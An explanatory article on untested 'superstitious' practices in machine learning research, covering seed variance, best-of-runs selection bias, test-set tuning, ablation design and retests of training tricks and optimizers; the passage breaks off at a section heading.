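# Superstitious practice in machine learning and its cost to AI safety research

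## What counts as a superstition in machine learning

In machine learning, engineers choose a flexible mathematical function and let an automatic procedure adjust it to fit data, instead of writing out the rules a program follows. Most current systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are functions made of many layers of simple arithmetic with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The people who build these networks use many default settings, rules of thumb and tricks (small changes to training, data or prompting that supposedly improve results). Much of this is folk knowledge that researchers pass on through conversation, code and example. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory is on its way, but even they concede that researchers have found their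 training methods largely by trial and error.

In machine learning, a superstition is a practice that people keep because it accompanied success, without a test showing that it caused the success. For example, a researcher adds a trick, the model improves, and the trick stays in the code, but nobody checks whether the model would have improved without it. Such practices persist because trial and error often fails to expose mistakes. The word describes the evidence for a practice, so careful researchers have superstitions too, and some superstitions do work. Superstitions matter for AI safety research, the study of whether AI systems behave dangerously and how to prevent it, because safety researchers use the same inherited tools to train and measure models.

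### What happens in a training run

A training run is one execution, from start to finish, of the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters. It usually begins with random parameters. The network processes a small batch of examples, a formula scores how wrong its outputs are (the score is the loss), and calculus supplies the gradient, which shows how the loss changes as each parameter changes. The procedure then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again with the next batch. Simon and colleagues write the simplest version of this step as

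θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where θ stands for the parameters, t counts the steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If η is too large, each step overshoots and the loss may never settle. If it is too small, the run crawls. Nothing in the equation fixes η, so the researcher has to choose it, and that makes it a hyperparameter: a setting that the researcher chooses and the model does not learn.

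Real runs involve many such choices. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), which trained a model to accept a false statement when the prompt presents it inside a special tag, used a typical set that included a learning rate of 0.00006, batches of 64 examples, three "warmup" steps at the start, a dropout rate of 0.05 and a seed of 42. A full set of settings that other researchers copy as one package is called a recipe. The study chose its learning rate with a sweep, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best. It tried three values and the lowest worked best, so a lower one might have done better still. The number of settings that researchers try for a method before they report its best result is its tuning budget.

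The seed is the number that determines the random elements of a run, such as the starting parameters. A run with seed 43 is as good an experiment as one with seed 42, but its score would differ, usually slightly but sometimes by more. Repeating the run with several seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance.

To find out whether a network has learned anything general, researchers score it on data it did not train on. The standard rule, given in the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is to use one held-out set (validation data) for decisions such as when to stop training, and a separate one (test data) for the final score. A researcher who uses the test data for both purposes fits those decisions to the test data, so the score no longer estimates how the network will do on new data.

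A baseline is the existing method that researchers compare a new one against. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. It directly tests a suspected superstition, because if a trick causes a system's success, removing it should make the system perform worse. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific dataset, as in the false-facts study.

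### Skinner's pigeons, and a second look at them

The psychological sense of "superstition" comes from B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). Skinner kept pigeons hungry, at 75 percent of their well-fed weight, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned counter-clockwise about the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

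Skinner attributed this behavior to accidental reward. The bird happens to be doing something when the food appears, so it tends to repeat the movement, which makes the next delivery more likely to coincide with it. After Skinner switched the clock off, one bird kept hopping from side to side more than 10,000 times before the hopping died away. He compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck.

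The food would have come anyway, but the bird never tried standing still. A research group can make the same mistake when it keeps a practice without testing whether the work succeeds without it.

*The "Superstition" Experiment* (Staddon and Simmelhag, 1971) complicates this account. It repeated the procedure with much closer observation. Four pigeons got food on a timer, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, while Simmelhag recorded each bird's behaviour second by second under sixteen headings. For comparison, some birds also worked under a rule that made the food depend on pecking a key. Just after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning in part-circles or flapping their wings. Later in the interval, each settled into one response and kept it up until the food came. In nearly every case, this was pecking at the wall that held the food opening.

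In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, the behaviour that most often coincided with food. On Skinner's account, accidental reward should have strengthened this behaviour. Instead it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. Pigeons peck at food, so Staddon and Simmelhag argued that a bird that can predict a meal begins food-related behaviour in advance, whatever it was doing when earlier meals arrived. They did not think this explained every case, since other laboratories had seen other rituals last for long periods. Fourteen years later, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) still treated the two accounts as rival hypotheses.

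Staddon and Simmelhag note that other laboratories quickly repeated Skinner's observations, and that the reliability of the effect and the plausibility of his explanation "effectively stifled further study". The repetitions confirmed that pigeons on a timer behave oddly, which both explanations predict. So for some twenty years psychologists accepted Skinner's account of superstition on evidence that also fit its rival.

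The re-examination changes little about the use of "superstition" here, so long as the definition does not depend on Skinner's mechanism. Nobody disputes that the rituals failed to bring the food, and the definition requires only that a practice be untested. The re-examination does give a reason to doubt that untested habits form at random. Hungry pigeons fell back on their usual behavior with food, and researchers who want a better model probably adopt practices that look as though they should improve one.

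A second borrowed phrase is "cargo cult." *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) recounts how islanders in Melanesia built wooden planes and bamboo control towers, hoping to bring back wartime supply flights. The physicist Richard Feynman gave the name "cargo cult science" to work that looks like research but lacks the self-criticism that makes research succeed.

### Four kinds of practice

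Before anyone runs a test, all tricks look alike to their users, because in each case they used the trick and the model worked. Tests and theory can separate tricks into four kinds.

Some tricks work, and researchers understand why. One is the shortcut connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes f(x) + x instead of f(x). The gradient that reaches an early layer is roughly a product of the derivatives of all the layers after it. In a simplified chain of fifty layers, each with a derivative of 0.01, the product is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the early layers learn nothing. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* points out, the derivative of f(x) + x is f′(x) + 1. With shortcuts, the product for the same chain is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6, so the gradient reaches the early layers. Researchers are also starting to understand how to set some hyperparameters. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role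 of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites theories of very wide networks that predict how the best learning rate changes with the size of the model.

Other tricks work, but the accepted explanation for them is wrong. The standard example is batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to each layer so that they have a mean of zero and a variance of one across each batch, then lets the network learn a new scale and offset. Its inventors introduced it in 2015 to reduce "internal covariate shift", in which training changes the early layers and so keeps shifting the inputs to the later layers, which have to keep adapting. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested that explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained an image-recognition network without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise that changed at every step. The noise made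 the layers' inputs less stable than in the network with no normalization. The noisy version still trained almost as well as the clean one and far better than the plain network, so stable inputs don't explain the benefit. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

They also measured the shift by how much a layer's gradient changed once the earlier layers had updated, and found that batch normalization often increased it. They propose that batch normalization smooths the loss, so that a gradient stays accurate over a longer step and higher learning rates can be used safely. Several other rescaling methods, which do nothing to keep the inputs stable, helped about as much. The noise experiment is strong evidence against the old explanation and weaker evidence for the new one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* still treats the new explanation as one side of an ongoing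 debate, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the old moving-target explanation.

Users of batch normalization can remove it and watch the network get worse, so using it is not a superstition by the definition above. The explanation given for why it works is a superstition, and this does practical harm because people design the next method according to why they think the last one worked.

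Other tricks worked in their original setting and stopped working outside it. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from memorising its examples. It became standard in the decade after 2012. It was originally used on networks that saw the same data many times, where memorising was the main danger. Developers of large language models usually show the model each document once, in a long first phase called pretraining, so the model has little chance to memorise. The dropout rate in language models fell from 0.5 in the early work to 0.1 in several well-known models and then, in practice, to zero, but without a thorough test.

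Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) supplied one in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They pretrained a BERT-type model, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia-type models, which predict the next word, at dropout rates between zero and 0.3. They also tried applying dropout only in the first 35 percent of training. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. The largest had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but developers of much larger models had already stopped using dropout in pretraining. Liu and colleagues kept dropout on when they fine-tuned the same models for several passes over a small dataset, which is close to dropout's original setting. Their result doesn't settle whether the 0.05 dropout rate in the false-facts recipe helps, because that run, though also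 a single pass, was fine-tuning.

Finally, some tricks never mattered. According to Quartz's *Google's engineers say that "magic spells" are ruining AI research*, a 2018 paper by the Google researcher Ali Rahimi and others describes a translation algorithm that worked better after researchers removed its "bells and whistles". Its creators evidently did not know which parts helped. Sometimes the whole method contributes nothing. *Show Your Work* (2019) cites findings that an apparent improvement can come purely from more intensive tuning, rather than from the new idea credited with it. Tricks are hardest to place in this category with certainty, because a part that contributes nothing to one model on one task might still help on another.

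### The alchemy dispute

Rahimi had made this complaint much more forcefully a few months earlier. In December 2017, he and Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, received the Test of Time award at NIPS, the field's largest conference, for an influential older paper. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy.

Rahimi credited alchemy with real achievements. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as saying that alchemists "invented metallurgy, ways to make medication", dyes and modern glass-making. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold and cure disease with leeches, and they had no good way to tell their sound beliefs from their false ones. Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but he did not want it behind systems that govern health care and civil debate.

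Yann LeCun, then the director of Facebook's AI research, answered the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering nearly always comes before theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the airplane before aerodynamics. He wrote that criticising a field because its theory lags is "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He also thought the attitude was dangerous. By his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because there was no mathematical guarantee that training would succeed, despite ample evidence that the networks worked. He likened this to looking for lost keys under a street light while knowing that they fell somewhere else.

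The point about history is serious. A rule against using methods before anyone can explain them would have deprived the field of most of what it now has, and much craft knowledge works before people know why. But it is not clear that Rahimi and Recht were proposing such a rule. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) wrote on behalf of both that the most important part of rigour was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted simple, controlled experiments, like those an experimental physicist would run on a puzzling system, and they regarded "because it worked" as a justification of last resort. They added that they used "alchemy" as the name of a method that gets practical results, not as an insult.

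So LeCun's examples answer a demand for theory, but the request in the addendum is for tests. An engine builder who knows no thermodynamics can still run the engine with a part removed and measure the difference. The two sides came closer once this was clear. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that Rahimi replied within hours that he was asking for "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun liked the idea but doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks would always exist, just as no general formula solves the equations of fluid flow. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post by a theorist, defended the request for simple theorems, arguing that someone who wants to understand the terrain, and doesn't need the keys tonight, does well to start where the light is.

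The addendum also corrects one of the speech's examples, a training run that broke after a mysterious change in how a computer rounded its numbers. A colleague found that the new rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into exactly 1, an invalid value that led to divisions by zero. Recht reported that this was an ordinary software bug and withdrew the stronger reading, but he kept two other cases in which merely changing the order of additions led to very different training results.

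François Chollet, also at Google, made the same complaint in a *Science* article by Matthew Hutson the following spring. He said people gravitated to "cargo-cult practices" and relied on "folklore and magic spells" (quoted in Willison, 2018). By "spells" he largely meant pet methods for choosing hyperparameters.

### Results that repeat and tools that nobody understands

Rahimi's charge resembles two other common criticisms of machine learning. One is that a trained network is a "black box", meaning that even its makers cannot follow how it reaches an answer. Live Science distinguishes this from Rahimi's charge, which was about the techniques researchers use to build the network rather than what happens inside it afterwards. The other criticism is that researchers cannot reproduce one another's results, usually because a paper leaves out the code, the settings or the random seeds that gave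 poor results.

A field can have trouble reproducing its results without having trouble explaining them, and vice versa. Batch normalization is among the most reproducible methods in machine learning, but experts still disagree about why it works. Conversely, a method may rest on clear mathematics while its published gain disappears when another group runs it. Nguyen treats reproducibility, predictability and explainability as separate criteria of scientific knowledge, and rates machine learning fairly high on reproducibility, at least when researchers do the work properly, because anyone can copy code and data.

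Nguyen also asks why nobody calls medicine alchemy, given that doctors prescribe many treatments without fully understanding how they work. His answer is that deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered networks, lacks tidy levels of explanation like medicine's molecules and cells, and that its internal features are hard to interpret. A simpler difference, and one more relevant to superstition, is that doctors can test a drug they cannot explain by giving half the patients a placebo.

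Good reproducibility can even help a superstition survive. Reproducing a result, in the strict sense, means rerunning the original code on the original data, while replicating it means testing the same claim with a new experiment. A rerun with the same settings includes the useless trick along with the useful ones, so it matches the reported score without showing that the trick has no effect.

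## How a useless trick comes to look useful

A trick that does nothing can still coincide with a better score, because a model's score depends partly on luck. Researchers make this more likely, usually without meaning to, through how they compare methods.

### Luck between runs

In image recognition, luck has a fairly small effect on the result of a single run. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained the same small network 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and changed only the seed. The average accuracy was 90.02 percent, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a run from the average) of 0.23 points. But the worst run scored 89.01 percent and the best 90.83, and Picard noted that computer-vision researchers treat a gap of that size as grounds for publication. Longer training raised the average but left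 the spread about the same. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, Picard tried 50 seeds on each of three pretrained networks and found gaps of about half a point between the best and worst runs. These gaps probably understate the luck in training from scratch, because all the runs for a given network started from the same pretrained parameters.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, is much noisier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages looked like the results of two different methods. A standard significance test gave p = 0.0016, which readers would normally take as strong evidence that one method was better, even though both groups used the same method.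 All the deep reinforcement learning papers that they reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018).

These results are old, but the problem persists. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first ranked recipes by single scores, and acknowledges that this meant "comparing interventions against zero, having assumed the noise was zero". Later runs with different seeds showed that the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the limited number of test questions, which is what the quoted error bar usually reflects.

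*Phantom Gains* (2026) examined several methods, including one that trains a model on its own majority answers, and found that changing the seed reversed that method's result. Three runs were scored on the same 175 problems. In the first, the model learned to solve 20 new problems and lost 11 that it had solved before. In the second it gained 19 and lost 29, and in the third it gained 18 and lost 24. A researcher who had run only the first seed would have reported an improvement. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared closely related versions of the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features meant to be readable by people. The same version scored best with all three training seeds on only 9 of 34 measures, and on 9 others a different version scored best with each seed.

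Luck can also hide a real effect, and an untested belief that a method fails can spread through a lab as easily as a belief that it works. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) studies an AI agent that operates websites by looking at screenshots and clicking. On a copy of a job site, the agent almost never clicked the filter for remote jobs, because it wrongly took the filter to be on already. In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey reported 0 successes out of 14 across four attempts to train the click into the agent, and concluded that training could not fix the fault. They then repeated one of the four training procedures five times. The agent made the correct click at 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 percent of the points where it should have, so they withdrew the claim.

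They also traced the sources of the variation by combining three fresh batches of training data with eight seeds each. On this task, the hardest of the three they examined, the choice of batch accounted for 48 percent of the variance and the seed for at most 10 percent. Most of the rest was variation between runs that neither explained. One configuration, retrained without any change, scored 5 percent and then 86 percent. Varying only the seed can therefore make a method look steadier than it is. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) had already listed this practice as a risky use of seeds, along with fixing a single seed for "replicability". He found risky uses in more than half of 85 language-processing papers.

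The usual formula for the number of runs that a comparison needs is

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

where n is the number of runs per method, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the improvement that the researcher hopes to detect. The 15.7 comes from asking for a test that detects a real effect 80 percent of the time and wrongly finds a difference 5 percent of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, gives the results for a standard deviation of 5 points. Confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. Almost nobody does 99 runs.

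### Reporting the best of several runs

Chance is as likely to lower a new trick's score as to raise it. But when researchers try several versions and report the best, chance tends to raise the reported score.

Suppose an old method and a new one are equally good. Both average 70.0 percent accuracy, and their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. The researchers run the old method once. They try 20 variants of the new one, which differ only in ways that have no effect, and report the best score. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The new method will therefore appear better by an average of 1.87 × 0.5, or about 0.9 points, purely by luck.

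| Variants tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Apparent gain, in points | Chance that the best variant beats the old method's single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 95% |

The last column can be worked out by counting runs, without the formula for the bell curve. With 20 variants there are 21 runs, and since the methods are equally good, each run is equally likely to come top. The old method's run therefore comes top one time in 21.

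Nobody in this example has to cheat or even know about the selection. Picard pointed out that researchers modify a model many times by trial and error before publishing, and that each change amounts to drawing a new seed, even if it has no other effect. Competing teams add more draws, and reviewers prefer the papers with the best scores. Rerunning the published code with the published seed will give 70.9 percent again, but a new seed will give about 70.0.

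If the old method also gets 20 tries, both scores rise by the same amount and the expected gap disappears. If the researchers run each variant with five seeds and compare the averages, the standard deviation of those averages falls to 0.22 points and the spurious gain to 0.42. To remove the spurious gain completely, they have to run the chosen variant again and report the new runs.

In practice some variants really are better than others, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show that the measured lead of the best candidate overstates its true lead by

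(1 − h) × σ × κ

where σ is now the spread of the candidates' measured scores, κ is the expected highest of that many normal draws (the 1.87 above), and h is the share of the variance between candidates that comes from real differences. In the worked example h is zero and the entire lead is luck. If half of the variance were real, half of the lead would be too.

Hu and Tang studied this in systems that improve themselves. In each of up to 20 rounds, a language model writes four new versions of its own instructions, scores them on a small set of questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. They also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the loop selected on 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the unused questions. When it selected on 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They found the same problem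 in GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser. With 16 questions on a task of sorting banking queries, GEPA's measured improvement was 18.8 points and the real improvement was 1.2. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the loops' average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

### Unequal tuning

When variants differ in quality, extra tries also find settings that work better, so a new method's higher score can be real but credited to the wrong cause. Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe a case from language modelling. A series of papers had attributed their gains to complex new network designs. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom then compared the designs under equal conditions and found that the gains had come from better tuning. Plain LSTMs, a type of network that had hardly changed since 1997,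 performed best.

Bad settings can also make a good baseline look weak. Henderson and colleagues ran PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, on a simulated hopping robot. PPO scored 2,790 with a network of two 64-unit layers and 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. They suggest that a larger network needs different values for other settings. A researcher who enlarged the network to suit a new method, then ran PPO at the same size with its other settings at their defaults, would conclude that PPO hardly works.

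Giving each method the same number of tries is fairer, but when that number is small, it favours whichever method is easier to tune, which may not be the better one. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 settings each for AdamW and Muon, two procedures for turning gradients into parameter updates. With one setting picked at random, AdamW fell 7.5 percent short of its best result on average and Muon 13.7 percent. With five tries, the shortfalls were 0.4 and 1.7 percent.

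### Choosing settings on the test set

Textbooks forbid choosing settings on the test data, but well-known projects do it, partly because of how benchmarks work. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, keeps the answers to its test questions private. The BERT and RoBERTa teams therefore used its development questions both to pick the best versions of their language models and to report scores.

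Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the damage by training 36,000 models. They took eight networks for each of five benchmarks, two in image classification and three from GLUE. For every network, they redrew the split between training, validation and test data 30 times, and each time trained it with 30 random combinations of settings. They then compared the test score of the model that had done best on the validation data with that of the model that had done best on the test data.

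Choosing on the test data inflated the score in all 40 combinations of network and benchmark. On CIFAR-10 the inflation was only 0.08 to 0.18 points. On RTE, a small GLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another, it was 1.3 to 2.8 points. In 35 of the 40 cases the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

Tuning on the test data changed the rankings much more when only one network was tuned that way. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one network on the test data and its rivals on the validation data, 18 of the 40 networks overtook a rival that they would otherwise have trailed. When they tuned every network on the test data, the scores rose by similar amounts and only 2 of the 40 overtook a rival, which in both cases had been less than a third of a point ahead, well within the noise. The study therefore finds the practice much less harmful than the textbooks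 suggest, provided that everyone in the comparison follows it. Fregonara and colleagues still do not endorse it, since the scores remain too high, and they ask researchers who tune this way to say so.

That is less reassuring for someone testing a trick than for someone ranking whole networks, because a trick often promises a gain of a fraction of a point, and differences that small did change the ranking. The study also used random search, so no attempt built on the results of earlier ones. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a person who repeatedly checks the test score and makes adjustments could fit the test data more closely. Hu and Tang's loops worked in roughly that way, on far fewer questions, and their scores were 13 to 20 points too high.

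### Comparing before training ends

Developers normally lower the learning rate gradually over a training run, and a model tends to reach its best performance only once the rate has come all the way down. Scores taken partway through are therefore misleading. Suppose a baseline and a new method both train for 100,000 steps and end up equally good, but each step of the new method takes less time, so it finishes in 18 hours and the baseline takes 24. At hour 18, a researcher would be comparing a finished model with one whose learning rate is still high, and would report a speed-up. If the researcher had shortened the baseline's learning rate schedule to end at hour 18, the two might have scored the same.

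In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) found this flaw in several of the papers whose methods they tested. They reran the methods against a baseline whose schedule always ended when the time ran out. One method, layer stacking, starts with a shallow network and doubles its depth by copying the layers. After six hours of training, a T5 language model trained with layer stacking scored 38.9 on a test of following instructions, against 34.2 for the baseline. After 24 hours it still scored 38.9, and the baseline scored 39.5. Layer stacking would be useful to anyone who has only six hours of computing, but copying it into long runs is superstition.

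An early lead can shrink with longer training, even when the schedules are fair. *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models* (2025) proposed a method that learned faster than its baseline on a handwritten-digit task, but reported that the baseline largely caught up when training was extended from 30 passes over the data to 100.

### How many accepted tricks are real

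All of these errors make it easier for a useless trick to pass its test. The harm this does depends on how many of the tricks people try work.

Say that researchers test 100 tricks, of which 10 help. Their tests detect 80 percent of real effects, so 8 of the 10 pass. Of the 90 useless tricks, 20 percent pass through luck or an unfair comparison, which makes 18. The lab adopts 26 tricks, and 8 of them are real. Every trick in the recipe has passed a test that is right four times out of five, and still more than two-thirds of them do nothing. In general, the share of accepted tricks that are real is

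(b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of all candidate tricks that help, d is the share of real effects that the test detects, and f is the share of useless tricks that pass.

Suppose 10 of 100 tricks work and the other 90 are useless. The loosest common rule is to run the model once with the trick and keep it if the score goes up. Half of the useless tricks pass that test, so about 45 of them are kept, and at most 18 percent of the tricks kept are real. If a stricter test lets through only 5 percent of the useless tricks and 8 of the 10 real ones, it accepts about 12 or 13 tricks, and 8 of those are real.

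There is little evidence on how many tricks help in practice. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often improved it, but only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites did, depending on the model and the task. At those rates, between 14 and 72 percent of the changes that pass the test in the example would be real improvements. Fairly small language models wrote the rewrites, and experienced engineers may guess better. Still, training recipes seem likely to follow a similar course, with easy gains early on and mostly useless or harmful changes later.

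Keeping every change that scores higher also means keeping some harmful ones. Hu and Tang calculate that if a change lowers the true score by one standard deviation of the measurement noise, this rule still accepts it about one time in six. The accepted changes appear, on average, to raise the score by half a standard deviation. On the banking task, their loops with 16 selection questions raised scores on those questions by 12.5 points, but actual performance ended 0.6 points below where it started, which is not a detectable change.

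### Why tricks accumulate

One good run is enough for a researcher to add a trick, but removing it takes far more runs because the researcher has to rule out even a small benefit. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a benefit of 0.2 points would be worth having, the standard sample-size formula gives about 100 runs with the trick and 100 without. Few people will do that many runs to remove a line of code that seems harmless.

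Removing a trick is also risky for whoever does it. If the next model disappoints, colleagues will suspect the removal, even when the real cause was an unlucky random seed. If a useless trick stays in, nobody notices. It also appears more useful over time, because once it is part of the default recipe, every good model the lab trains contains it.

When a lab keeps a configuration because of a lucky score, later changes also have to beat a number that the configuration itself could not repeat. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. They found signs of it in their loops but could not establish that it made them miss real improvements.

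Demanding more evidence before accepting a change can leave a lab with a worse system. In the same experiments, Hu and Tang replaced the loose rule with a standard significance test. On a question-sorting task where real gains were available, the loops using the test missed most of them and finished 7 to 12 points behind those using the loose rule. None of the stricter rules they tried beat the loose one over whole runs. Accepting changes on weak evidence can therefore be a sensible way to build a system quickly, though it is a poor way to find out which changes worked.

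### Changes that arrive together, and what ablation shows

Lipton and Steinhardt complain that papers too often propose many tweaks at once without proper ablations, even though sometimes just one of them produces the gain. Readers then believe they need all the tweaks.

Sahu and Pandey give a clear example from their own method, which rewards an agent for good actions and also trains it to copy the correct action from a stronger model. They used it to teach their agent to stop once it had placed an order. With the full method, the agent stopped at 97 percent of the points where it should have. With the reward alone it stopped at 0 percent, and with copying alone at 100 percent. The agent had never tried stopping on its own, so the reward had nothing to reinforce. If the paper had given only the 97 percent, anyone using the method would have included both parts. Sahu and Pandey think the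 reward is useful for other faults, where the agent has to unlearn something it already does.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two basic designs for an ablation. A researcher can remove parts from the full system one at a time or add them to the baseline one at a time. The usual advice is never to change two things at once. *NanoResearch* (2026), which automates research with AI agents, includes this rule in the agents' instructions, on the grounds that combined changes make it impossible to tell which one had the effect.

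Changing one thing at a time measures what a part contributes while everything else stays as it is. That can mislead when parts affect one another. Take two tricks, A and B, and a baseline that scores 70:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B work only as a pair | 70 | 70 | 70 | 72 |
| A and B do the same job | 70 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

Suppose two tricks, A and B, together raise a system's score by 2 points. If they work only as a pair, removing either one lowers the score by 2 points. Each trick then appears responsible for the whole gain, but a second lab that adopts only A gains nothing. If either trick alone gives the full gain, removing just one leaves the score unchanged. A researcher could conclude that both are superstitions, remove both, and lose the 2 points. This is one way craft knowledge can be right when an ablation seems to refute it.

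Testing all four combinations of two parts reveals the problem. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, uses the standard measure of interaction, which is the score with both parts, minus the score with each part alone, plus the score with neither. The result is zero if the parts do not affect each other. For the pair in the table it is 72 − 70 − 70 + 70 = 2, and for the duplicates it is 72 − 72 − 72 + 70 = −2. The number of combinations doubles with every part, so a system with four parts needs 16. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested only 8 of the 16, chosen so that the effect of each single part would not be confused with the interaction of any two. The measure is also noisier than a simple comparison because it combines the random variation in four scores instead of two.

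An ablation result holds only for the setting in which someone ran the ablation. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, studied Mixup, which trains a model on blends of two examples, and label smoothing, which makes the target answers slightly less certain. They prove that adding Mixup to label smoothing changes nothing for the simplest linear models, but does change the result once the model or the loss formula is different. A researcher who found Mixup useless in the linear case would therefore be wrong to conclude that it is useless in general.

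Unequal tuning can also bias an ablation. Researchers usually choose the learning rate and other settings for the full system, so when they remove a part, the rest runs on settings that no longer suit it. Some of the drop in the score then comes from the mismatch, and the part looks more important than it is. Retuning after each removal fixes this but takes many more training runs.

Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". Removing batch normalization shows that it helps, for instance, but it took the noise experiment by Santurkar and colleagues to show that the accepted reason was wrong. Developers can also get very good results without such understanding. In *EXATUNE*, Dick and Lonsway (2026) trained small models for tabular data with all 285,080 combinations in a grid of settings and compared the results with what ordinary search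 methods find in 100 tries. The searches missed many of the interactions between settings, yet their best scores were on average only 0.001 to 0.002 below the true best. A developer who only wants a good model therefore has little reason to find out which settings matter.

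## Training tricks that were retested

Since 2025, several research groups have retested popular training tricks against older methods tuned just as carefully. Most of the tricks helped less than their inventors had reported, and many helped only with certain models or data, but some of the gains remained.

### AdamW and its rivals

The largest retests concern optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into parameter updates. AdamW, the usual choice for language models for nearly a decade, keeps two running averages for every parameter instead of using the latest gradient alone. The average m follows recent gradients, so one unusual batch cannot change the direction of a step by much. The average v follows recent squared gradients, which shows how large that parameter's gradients usually are. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026)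 write the update as

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η × mₜ / (√vₜ + ε) − η × λ × wₜ

where w is the parameter, η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one parameter's gradient is steadily 0.001 and another's is steadily 1. For both of them m divided by √v is about 1, so both move by about η per step. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, by an amount that λ controls. The older Adam method mixed this shrinking into the gradient, so the division by √v distorted it, and AdamW separates the two. The averages take up a lot of memory. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, puts the cost at about 8 gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters.

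Competing optimizers change different parts of AdamW's update rule. MARS and Nesterov AdamW use better gradient estimates to reduce noise, and AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average. Lion keeps a single average, which saves memory, and uses only its sign, so every parameter moves by the same amount. Sophia estimates how sharply the loss curves and takes smaller steps where it curves more.

Muon, SOAP and Kron use the fact that most of a network's parameters sit in matrices. AdamW rescales each entry of a matrix separately and ignores how the rows and columns vary together. Muon replaces the whole matrix of averaged gradients with approximately the nearest orthogonal matrix. The update then pushes about equally hard in every independent direction, whereas the raw gradient would push mostly in the few directions where it is largest.

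### Claimed speedups and a well-tuned baseline

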